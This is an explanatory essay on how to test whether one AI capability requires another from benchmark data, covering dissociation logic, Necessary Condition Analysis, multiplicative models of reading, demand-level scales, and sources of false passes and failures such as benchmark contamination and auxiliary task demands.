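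The same reasoning applies to AI models, with general ability in place of the resource. A model scoring 80% on a reasoning test and 70% on a retrieval test means little, because the two percentages have no common unit. The scores mean more if one model retrieves better than another but reasons worse, and both differences are too large to be noise. No single ability could explain that pattern, although a single system might, as Plunkett and Bandelow's network showed.

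A crossing of this kind doesn't count against the claim that reasoning requires retrieval, as long as the better reasoner passes the retrieval test. Crossings among models that have X therefore help evaluators who believe in a requirement, because they weaken the main rival explanation without contradicting the requirement.

### Reversed association

The argument about crossings assumes that having more of the resource never lowers a score, but on some tests it does. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that models that refuse requests more strictly tend to score higher on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Two models that differ only in strictness would therefore cross, even though a single trait explains both scores.

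Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stronger pattern that deals with this, called a reversed association. Performance on the two tasks changes in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. If both tasks depend on one process, and each score either always rises or always falls as that process improves, then a graph of one score against the other must also always rise or always fall, so the process can't produce both kinds of change. For the two refusal tests, a reversed association would require another pair of models, one of which did better on both tests. Something besides strictness would then have to be affecting the scores.

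The evidence researchers need depends on what they assume about the curves. The conditions below come from *Beyond Existence* by Kadlec and van Rooij, who call a curve monotonic if it never changes direction.

| Assumption about the two tasks | What rules out a single process |
|---|---|
| At most one curve is monotonic | Neither pattern |
| Both are monotonic, possibly in opposite directions | A reversed association |
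| Both are monotonic in the same direction | A crossing is enough |

The last row seems reasonable for most pairs of capability benchmarks, since greater ability should rarely lower a score, but it would be risky for tests that penalise caution or long answers.

Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association shows that the underlying processes are functionally independent, meaning that the level of one does not determine the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij refute this with a counterexample in which p₂ = −p₁², so the first process completely determines the second. The score on one task is p₁ + p₂, which rises from 0 to 0.25 as p₁ grows from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as p₁ reaches 1. If the score on another task rises with p₁, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions. This is a reversed association, even though the second process depends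 entirely on the first.

A reversed association is thus evidence for more than one process, but it doesn't show that the processes are independent, and one capability could still require another. Even the inference to more than one process can be disputed. *State-trace analysis* (2014), a paper on graphs that plot performance on one task against performance on another, argues that points on separate curves may result from changing one parameter of what most theorists would call a single system.

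### Judging a dissociation against the correlation

Because real scores are noisy and models have specific strengths as well as a general level of ability, a few dissociations are likely between any two tests. The relevant comparison is between the number observed and the number that the correlation between the tests would predict.

Bates and colleagues illustrate this with Fred and Charlie, one of whom is a wanted criminal known only to be "very unusual". Fred is fairly close to the average on two measures, and Charlie is extreme on both. If the measures are unrelated, Charlie is the obvious suspect. But if they correlate at 0.9, Charlie's two extreme scores are expected to go together, while Fred's moderate scores are an odd combination, so the police should arrest Fred.

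Bates and colleagues then looked at 157 patients in Rome, most of whom had had strokes. The patients' scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84. If the two abilities were independent, about 79 patients should have been above average on one and below average on the other, but only 20 were. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.84 would produce about 29 such patients, so 20 is no sign that the two abilities diverge unusually often. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point about a neural network with a single route for its task, whose apparent double dissociations were just the extremes expected from a normal distribution.

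For a requirement, the worry is the opposite one, that an empty cell may be no more than the correlation predicts. Suppose 60 models have normally distributed scores on X and Y that correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, and that Y does not require X. The number of models that should pass only Y depends heavily on how hard the two tests are:

| Share that pass X | Share that pass Y | Expected to pass only Y |
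|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 |
| 30% | 70% | 24 |

In the top row, which has the same pass rates as the opening example, there is a 70% chance that no model passes only Y, so an empty cell there is hardly informative. In the middle row, the chance is about 1 in 800 if the models are independent, so an empty cell would be good evidence that something more than a general factor links the two capabilities.

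### Designs that separate difficulty from dependence

The middle row describes tests matched for difficulty, so that equal numbers of models pass each. If Y requires X, no model should pass only Y. Because the numbers are equal, no model should pass only X either, and X looks sufficient as well as necessary. Evidence that X is not sufficient then has to come from a harder version of Y.

Evaluators can probably best match the tests by simplifying everything in Y except its need for X. For reasoning over a long document, they could replace a question that requires linking several biographies with one about which of two people is older. They should check the match on the models they are studying, because difficulty depends on training. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that neural networks usually learn regular items faster than irregular ones and, when damaged, lose them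 later, but an irregular item can be more robust than a regular one if it is frequent enough in training. Human ratings of difficulty could therefore be badly wrong for a language model.

Evaluators can also pair an easy Y with a hard X, as in the bottom row. If the tests differ only in difficulty, many models should pass Y and fail X, about 24 of the 60 in this example. If Y does require what X tests, the bottom row can't occur, because making the rest of Y easier will raise the pass rate on Y only until it matches the pass rate on X.

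The hard test must measure the same X that the easy Y needs. Otherwise X will seem unnecessary even when Y requires it, as happened when Yang and colleagues compared age differences with the retrieval of all kinds of facts. For the long document, a fair way to pair the tests would be to hide two birth dates among many similar ones, test whether models can find those dates, and then ask them which person is older. A model that can't find the dates can still guess correctly half the time, so each model would need to answer many such questions.

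Evaluators could instead compare models of similar overall ability, using scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. If the dissociation appears only because Y is harder than X, models that fail X should pass Y as often as those that pass X. If Y really requires X, every model that fails X should also fail Y, while models that pass X may pass or fail Y.

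Researchers already use controls of this kind for other purposes. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a creativity factor across 83 models that remained after statistically controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters so that size would not determine the rankings. Among these models, two tests of commonsense reasoning, SIQA and PIQA, had a rank correlation of only 0.058, so models of similar size can evidently have quite different strengths.

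The index should leave out the tests of X and Y, since otherwise it partly measures what it is supposed to control for. Even then, of two models with the same index score, the one that does better on X may be slightly more able overall, which would also help it on Y. X and Y may also share a second factor. When Zhu predicted models' scores on economic benchmarks from the other benchmarks, a single index explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, although the three-factor advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. So a correlation between X and Y that remains after controlling for the index is weaker evidence that Y requires X than the one-sided pattern, in which no model that fails X passes Y.

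This comparison also needs some models that are strong overall and weak at X. The opening example has none near the pass mark for Y, because every model with an ability above 30 passes X. Such models may also be rare in practice. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the AI systems it tested had profiles of similar shape and differed mainly in overall level. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes more generally that if a capability varies too little across existing models, their scores cannot reveal it as a separate dimension.

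Researchers may therefore have to train models with unusual profiles. They could train a series of models that are alike except that some see very little of the material that teaches X, and confirm that these are weak at X but otherwise strong. If difficulty alone explains the dissociation, the strongest of these X-poor models should still pass Y. If Y requires X, they should all fail Y, however good they are at everything else. A model trained heavily on X and little else would be less useful, because its failure on Y would show only that X is not sufficient.

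A requirement that seems to hold in ordinary samples can fail for systems with unusual profiles. Presumably every human Go champion can hold a conversation, so someone who studied only humans might suspect that playing Go at that level requires language. But AlphaGo, as Epoch AI notes, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. It counts as a violating case only if the requirement is meant to cover systems like it, and someone who cares only about people or chatbots can reasonably exclude it.

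Such training may also fail to produce models that are weak at X but still strong elsewhere. A model might learn X from material that seemed unrelated, or become weaker overall when researchers remove that material. Either result might mean that the two capabilities are closely linked, as they would be in Epoch AI's deep world, or that the researchers removed too little or too much. Until the training produces such models, researchers have not tested whether X is required.

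## Minimum levels when scores are continuous

Most benchmarks report percentages instead of passes and failures. The claim that Y requires X then means that a score of y on the target requires a score of at least x on the prerequisite. For example, a model might need at least 70% on retrieval to score more than 40% on reasoning.

Correlation and regression don't test for a minimum level. A regression line shows how the average reasoning score changes as retrieval improves, whereas a minimum level concerns the best reasoning score that a model with poor retrieval can reach. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis as a Complement* (Greco, Guilera and colleagues, 2022) describes a study which concluded that university students had to attend at least half of their classes to reach a grade of 90%. Some students with almost perfect attendance still got less than 70%. A correlation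 would combine these two facts into one number, just as it combines the four cells when models only pass or fail.

### The empty corner

Jan Dul proposed a method for such claims in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (2016). It starts with a scatter plot with the prerequisite, X, on the horizontal axis and the target, Y, on the vertical axis. If high scores on Y require high scores on X, the upper-left corner should be empty. This corner corresponds to the cell for violating cases when scores are not continuous.

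The next step is to draw a ceiling line along the top of the data. The simplest version is a staircase. Moving from left to right, it stays level until it reaches a case with a higher Y than any before it, then steps up to that case. Another version is a straight line fitted through the corners of the staircase, which can leave a few cases above it. The effect size, d, is the empty area above the ceiling line divided by the area of the rectangle between the lowest and highest observed scores on both axes.

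*Predicting the Significance of Necessity* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2019) gives an example in which both scores run from 1 to 9. The highest possible Y is 3 when X is 1, and it rises by one with each step in X until it reaches 9. The empty columns above these limits have heights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 21. The whole plot measures 8 by 8, so the effect size is d = 21/64 = 0.328. By the usual labels, this effect is large (0.3 to 0.5). Effects below 0.1 are small, those from 0.1 to 0.3 are medium, and those above 0.5 are very large.

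A corner can be empty by chance, so users of the method also run a permutation test. They keep the X scores in place, shuffle the Y scores among the cases, and recalculate d, usually thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which d is at least as large as in the real data.

Suppose six models have these scores:

| Model | Retrieval (X) | Reasoning (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 |
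| B | 60 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 50 |
| E | 90 | 80 |
| F | 100 | 70 |

The staircase is at 40 until retrieval reaches 70, then at 60 until retrieval reaches 90, and then at 80. The empty area is 20 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 1,200, and the whole plot covers 50 × 50 = 2,500, so d is 0.48. Of the 720 ways to shuffle six reasoning scores, 34 give a d of at least 0.48, so p is 0.047.

Finally, a bottleneck table reads the ceiling line in reverse and lists the lowest X for each level of Y:

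| Reasoning score | Retrieval score needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 | No minimum |
| Above 40 and up to 60 | 70 |
| Above 60 and up to 80 | 90 |

Retrieval is not sufficient in this example, because model F retrieves perfectly and still reasons worse than model E.

According to *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a page from ERIM, the Rotterdam institute that supports the method, researchers need a theoretical reason, an effect of at least about 0.1, and a small p-value before they conclude that X is necessary for Y. The six models meet the last two conditions. According to *Chapter 2 Theory* in the method's online handbook, the theoretical reason should explain why nothing else could compensate for a lack of X. Researchers should also show that X comes before Y, because the same corner would be empty if having Y were enough to produce X.

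### Outliers and the range of the sample

Both d and the bottleneck table depend on a few extreme cases. If a seventh model scores 55 on retrieval and 75 on reasoning, d falls from 0.48 to 0.15, and the retrieval score needed for 70 on reasoning drops from 90 to 55. If the seventh model is instead a tiny one that scores zero on both tests, d rises to 0.65, even though its scores are no evidence of what good reasoning requires.

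*Data analysis*, another chapter of the handbook, defines an outlier as a case whose removal changes d greatly. Researchers often remove outliers, but the model that scored 55 and 75 may be a violating case, so it makes sense to retest it instead.

The same chapter includes a bottleneck table based on real data from 108 salespeople. The highest level of sales performance appears to require a sociability score at 98.4% of the observed range. But 106 of the 108 people fell short of that level, so the figure is based on two people at most.

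Larger samples don't fully solve the problem. In *The Bare Necessities of NCA* (2026), Feraco simulated pairs of scores with a correlation of about 0.40 and no minimum level built in. The average d was 0.201 with 250 cases and 0.172 with 10,000, because a larger sample puts more cases in the sparse corner. The scoring scale mattered more. When simulated questionnaires had seven answer options instead of four, the average d rose from 0.080 to 0.165, while the correlation hardly changed. Restricting the sample to one end of either scale also changed d, to between about 0.096 and 0.133 depending on which end. An evaluator who changes how a benchmark awards partial credit, or leaves out the weakest models, could therefore change the apparent requirement without learning anything new about the models.

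### What correlation alone can produce

As with passes and failures, the corner can be largely empty even when X and Y are unrelated, if most cases score high on X and low on Y. Sorjonen and Melin pointed this out in 2017. The permutation test accounts for it because the corner would be just as empty after shuffling the scores.

In a 2019 paper, Sorjonen and Melin tested the permutation test itself on simulated data, controlling how much of the upper-left and lower-right corners was empty. When neither corner was emptied, the test gave a significant result about 5% of the time, as it should. They then emptied only the lower-right corner, so that a high X ruled out a low Y. This makes X partly sufficient for Y but no more necessary, yet significant results for the upper-left corner became more common. They called this paradoxical in a method meant to find conditions that are necessary but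 not sufficient. They explained that shuffling changes the points' X values but not their Y values. When few points have a low Y, more of the shuffled points land in the upper-left corner, so the real corner looks unusually empty by comparison.

Dul, van der Laan and colleagues (2019), in *Necessary Condition Analysis*, replied that the critics had misread the test. Its null hypothesis is that X and Y are unrelated. When a high X rules out a low Y, the two are related, so the test should reject that hypothesis. A significant result means the empty corner is not random, but it doesn't show that necessity is the reason. The reply is correct about the statistics, but the test is of limited use to evaluators because the general factor in model scores makes almost any two benchmarks related.

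The critics have since proposed a stricter comparison. They simulate many datasets with the same size and correlation as the real one but no requirement, and calculate d in each. They call the middle 95% of these values the "range of spuriousness", and would accept a claim of necessity only if the real d is above it. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Questionable necessity effects on suicidal ideation*, applied this test to a study that had concluded that feeling like a burden to others is necessary for suicidal thoughts. The real d was 0.26, which is within the range of 0.23 to 0.43 expected from correlation alone. They showed that a single underlying factor, general mental health problems, could explain the data. They also warned that it could be dangerous to regard people with low scores for feeling like a burden as immune.

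The six models are a small example of this. Their two scores correlate at 0.83. Of the 720 possible shuffles, nine have exactly this correlation, and in all nine d is either 0.48 or 0.52. The empty corner therefore adds no information beyond the correlation, even though it was significant in the permutation test.

In *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace* (2026), Sorjonen and colleagues re-examined a survey of 1,384 French workers. Every reported effect fell *below* the range, meaning the corner was fuller than the correlation would predict. This doesn't support a requirement, but it may partly reflect how the comparison works. In the study of suicidal thoughts, at least, the simulated scores were continuous and normally distributed, whereas questionnaire scores come in steps. Feraco's results show how much this difference matters.

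Defenders of the method can also point out that a requirement may cause the correlation. ERIM's *Chapter 6 NCA's statistics* includes a simulation in which this happens. In such cases, demanding a larger effect than the correlation predicts will sometimes lead researchers to dismiss a real requirement. Sorjonen and colleagues accept that an effect within or below the range doesn't prove that X is unnecessary, only that the data give no reason to think it is necessary. ERIM maintains that the method rarely errs in either direction when researchers apply all three criteria. Much then depends on the theoretical reason, and Sorjonen and Melin doubt that one is hard to supply, because people easily find justifications for a result they have already seen. Evaluators could reduce that risk by writing down the expected minimum before they test any models.

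### Sums, products and minimums

A scatter plot of X and Y leaves out everything else that Y depends on. Evaluators who can measure the other components can ask how the components combine. Suppose a task has two, a and b, each scored from 0 to 1. Three simple formulas are the sum (halved here so that it stays between 0 and 1), the product and the minimum:

| Components a and b | (a + b)/2 | a × b | min(a, b) |
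|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The sum describes a compensatory task, in which strength in one component makes up for weakness in the other. The minimum describes a strictly conjunctive task, in which the weaker component sets the result. The product is between the two, because a stronger b always helps unless a is zero. *Understanding the success factors of MOOCs' retention intention*, a study of online courses that uses Dul's method, describes necessity as multiplication because a product is zero when one component is zero, but the minimum is also zero in that case.

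Even the sum can create minimum levels. If b cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.8 requires a to be at least 0.6. In a population that contained every combination of a and b, Dul's method would give the sum a d of 0.25, which counts as a medium effect, even though the sum is fully compensatory. So a high score can require a minimum level of a capability that is replaceable at lower scores. The method would give 0.5 for both the product and the minimum, because both have the same ceiling, so it couldn't distinguish them.

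The formulas do differ in how much b helps at different levels of a. Suppose b improves from 0.5 to 0.9. With the sum, the task score rises by 0.2 regardless of a. With the product, it rises by 0.12 if a is 0.3 and by 0.36 if a is 0.9. With the minimum, it doesn't rise at all if a is 0.3 and rises by 0.4 if a is 0.9.

In practice this test needs systems that are much stronger in one component than the other. If both components are between 0.6 and 1, the product never differs from the weighted sum 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.64 by more than 0.04, a difference smaller than the noise in many benchmarks. The scoring scale also matters, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Systems that almost completely lack one component are the most informative, because no change of scale will turn a score of zero into a good one.

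### The Simple View of Reading

Reading researchers have worked with a formula of this kind for decades. Philip Gough and William Tunmer (1986), in *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability*, proposed that reading comprehension is the product of decoding and language comprehension:

R = D × C

Decoding is the ability to recognise printed words, and language comprehension is the ability to understand the same material when someone says it aloud. Both range from 0 to 1. A child who can't recognise any words won't understand anything on the page, and neither will someone who reads aloud fluently in a language they don't know.

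Two groups of readers show that neither decoding nor language comprehension is sufficient for reading comprehension. People with dyslexia have trouble decoding, and many have difficulty understanding text even though they understand spoken language well. Children with hyperlexia read words aloud far better than they understand them, and their reading comprehension is also poor. Together these groups form a double dissociation between decoding and language comprehension, so neither seems to require the other. The evidence that reading requires both comes from elsewhere, partly from an analysis of the task, since a reader has to get the words from the page and then make sense of them. The prerequisite mustn't be defined too narrowly. If decoding meant sounding words out, patients like GR would count against the claim that reading requires it, because he got some meaning from words he couldn't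 pronounce.

Wesley Hoover and Philip Gough (1990), in *The Simple View of Reading*, tested the formula on bilingual children in the first four years of school. The sum of decoding and listening comprehension predicted reading comprehension well, but including their product improved the prediction significantly. They also plotted reading comprehension against listening comprehension for children at different levels of decoding. If reading comprehension is the product of the two skills, the lines should all start at zero and get steeper as decoding improves, which is what they found. If it were the sum, the lines would be parallel and start at different heights. If it were the minimum, the lines would also start at zero, but they would flatten once listening comprehension overtook decoding.

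They also found that decoding and listening comprehension tended to correlate negatively among poor readers. This is weaker evidence for the product, because a sum predicts it too. Under either model, a child who decodes well but reads badly must have poor language comprehension.

### Demand levels in ADeLe

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is the most developed attempt to compare an AI model's component capabilities with what a task needs. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural sciences. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 benchmark questions on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, a false-belief puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

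The ADeLe Team then gave the questions to 15 models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions at each level whose other demands were no higher, and plotted the model's success rate against the level. Its ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. Unlike d, this number doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. The team sees this as a major advantage over factor analysis, which misses capabilities that vary too little across current models.

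Zhou and colleagues explain failures by comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands. If the abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, they predict failure because the second ability is too low. This treats the task as conjunctive, meaning that every ability must meet its demand. Their data allow a partial check of that assumption. They turned each gap between ability and demand into a probability, added the chance of guessing correctly, and combined the 19 numbers with different kinds of average. The arithmetic mean works like the sum and the geometric mean like the product. They measured each formula's accuracy by how often it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where chance is 0.5.

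The arithmetic mean scored 0.741, the geometric mean 0.738, and a compromise between them 0.757. Zhou and colleagues argue that the compromise does best because large shortfalls are the most informative, while the geometric mean may give too much weight to one or two of them. But the differences are small, and they don't report results for the minimum, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer a conjunctive rule to a compensatory one. One likely reason the differences are small is that questions with one high demand tend to have several, so all the formulas make similar predictions. A method that can learn interactions between demands scored 0.84, against 0.80 for one that only adds them up. That hints that the effects of the demands don't simply add up, although the first method can also learn curves and thresholds for a single demand.

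A rating is also only a judgement that a question requires a capability. If a model often succeeds on questions rated far above its measured ability, either it can answer them another way or the rubric's ratings are too high.

### A requirement created by a scoring rule

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark of 223 professional tasks, builds a requirement into its scores. It is meant to test whether models recognise what kind of problem they face before they try to solve it. In one task, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline. A good adviser would infer that the buyer probably thinks the company is worth more than the offer, but models tend to take the offer at face value and calculate whether the price is fair.

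Each answer faces 15 yes-or-no criteria, five of which are mandatory. If an answer fails any mandatory criterion, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g is the share of five "good-to-have" criteria that it meets and i is the share of five "ideal" ones. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks.

A scatter plot of these answers, with the share of mandatory criteria met on the horizontal axis and the final score on the vertical axis, would have a d of exactly 1, because the formula puts every answer that misses a mandatory criterion at the bottom of the plot. Meeting the mandatory criteria is therefore a requirement by definition. It may be a good definition, since Maloo argues that polished advice on the wrong problem is worse than useless, but the final scores can't be evidence that good professional work requires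 recognising the problem.

The criteria outside the gate are more informative. On the tasks where Opus 4.6 scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, and GPT-5.4 met 55%. So models can fail the gate and still do much of what those criteria measure, such as using the data carefully and considering unusual cases. When Opus 4.6 did pass, its average score of 82.6% implies it earned about 71% of the credit for the other ten criteria. Passing the gate may therefore be associated with somewhat better work on the other criteria, but the 60% and 71% figures cover different criteria and tasks.

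The gate may also make failures of recognition look more common than they are. If a model met each mandatory criterion 77% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five on only about 27% of tasks. One of the five usually checks whether the model picked up plain facts from the documents, so some zeros may come from missed facts rather than failed recognition. Maloo reports that models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly, and proposes running the same tasks with a hint about the kind of problem. If the hint raised the pass rate, the missing capability would be recognition. Maloo has not yet run that experiment.

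## Whether the tests measure the two capabilities

Anyone who infers a requirement from scores assumes that the test of X measures X and that the test of Y measures Y. Either assumption can fail in two ways. A model may pass without having the capability (a false pass, or guess) or fail despite having it (a false failure, or slip). Each error affects both halves of the claim that X is necessary but not sufficient for Y:

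| Error | Example with long documents | Violating cases (Y without X) | Cases of X without Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass on X | A model remembers a fact from training and never finds it in the text | Hides real ones | Creates false ones |
| False failure on X | A model finds the fact but answers in the wrong format | Creates false ones | Hides real ones |
| False pass on Y | A model guesses which of two people is older | Creates false ones | Hides real ones |
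| False failure on Y | A model reasons correctly but runs out of space for its answer | Hides real ones | Creates false ones |

False passes on the test of X and false failures on the test of Y both make X look necessary but not sufficient for Y, whether or not it is. Suppose three models have Y without X. If half the models without X pass the test of X anyway, and a fifth of the models with Y fail the test of Y, each of the three has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of failing the test of X and passing the test of Y, the result that would count against X being necessary. The chance that none of the three does so is 0.6³, or about 22%.

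### False passes

One cause of false passes is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or something close to them. Developers usually try to remove word-for-word copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for looser copies in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They counted a training item as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, even if the wording differed. In about 260 gigabytes of text, they found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems in a harder set from CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

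They also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half they left out. With duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Writing new questions in the style of the old ones is therefore a poor check for contamination. The gains didn't extend to a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so a real improvement might not have shown up. They found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows only how much contamination could inflate MuSR scores, not how much it has.

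A model can also pass by using a cue that the test's designers didn't intend. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was reading facial expressions to tell when to stop tapping. Before Pfungst's tests, Hans would have looked like a violating case for the claim that arithmetic requires language.

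Mitchell's group found something similar, though less extreme, in AI models. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The group asked models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve the puzzles and state the rule. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Many of the models' other rules relied on superficial details, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzles. Accuracy alone would have overstated how well these models grasped the concepts.

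### Both errors in one benchmark

In the 2026 workshop paper *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul argues that ranking models requires only reliability, whereas claiming that a model has a capability requires validity, meaning that its success extends beyond the benchmark. Paul finds that rankings hardly changed across 264,761 paraphrased questions, but that scores fell on successor tests with a new structure. Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. The claim that one capability requires another depends on which models have each capability, so it needs validity.

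But neither drop is clear evidence of false passes on the older test. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal, so it also tests exploration and memory. The 0.37% score is also out of date. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to the test). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a special set-up.

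The drop on SWE-bench is harder to interpret because both versions are flawed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and a model solves one if its code passes tests it can't see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 often failed. They judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be extremely difficult or impossible because of flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

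OpenAI also found false passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 50 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed what some of the hidden tests required, but contamination seems more likely to explain most of these passes.

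OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. If that is right, a model with no inside information could score at most 76% to 85%. The 77.8% score may therefore be close to the ceiling, and flaws in the two tests could explain the entire drop from 93.9%.

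The errors an audit finds also depend on which cases the auditors examine. OpenAI's engineers reviewed problems that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find correct solutions that fail the tests but a poor way to find wrong solutions that pass. An evaluator who examines only the violating cases can miss errors in the same way, because some models that pass both tests may have passed the test of X without having X.

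### False failures

Psychologists who study infants have long worried that babies can fail a test of an ability they have. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know the toy still exists. As Mitchell explains, many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

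Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A task demand is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the capability the test is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the test more difficult without adding one.

One of their experiments tested grammar in two ways. In the demanding version, they showed a model two sentences and asked it to reply "1" or "2" for the more grammatical one. In the simpler version, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Across 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, scores were generally higher on the simpler version, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. They found the same tendency when models predicted words and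 completed number patterns.

A test of Y can make X look necessary for Y when it isn't, if the test makes extra demands that are hardest for weak models. Weak models are the most likely to lack X, so evaluators would expect to find cases of Y without X among them. But these models will tend to fail a demanding test of Y even if they have Y, so evaluators will miss the cases that show X isn't necessary.

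When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points in its training, its abilities appeared earlier with the simpler methods. Researchers could therefore be wrong about whether X emerges before Y if one test is more demanding than the other.

Reducing a test's demands can let models pass without the capability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank also used trick questions, such as the price of a coat if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the simpler version, a model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the correct answer, $1.50, than to the intuitive one, $3. Some small models did so but assigned much higher probabilities to other, stranger answers than to either, so they would have passed without being able to solve the problem.

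These models are old, and the gap shrinks with size and training, so today's leading models probably have little trouble replying "1" or "2". But they still face heavier demands. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. More reasoning doesn't explain the higher score, because the lower one came at maximum reasoning effort, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The 62.7% may be the fairer score if managing one's own notes is part of the capability, but otherwise it includes many false failures.

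Poor prompting can have a similar effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also have a capability that it doesn't use unless someone asks. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the responses solved a problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or the like. When Shigemura asked for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them 80% to 87% of the time. The study is small, one person classified all the outputs, and listing examples is easier than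 building a story around one. But it illustrates why a test that counts only unprompted uses of a capability partly measures the model's habits.

### Which demands are auxiliary

A demand is auxiliary if passing the test requires it but the capability itself does not. Evaluators who overlook such a demand may mistake a requirement of the test for a requirement of the capability.

BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, may also measure reasoning. One question reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason poorly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Someone who relied on BBQ could easily conclude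 that being unbiased requires good reasoning, when good reasoning may be needed only for the test.

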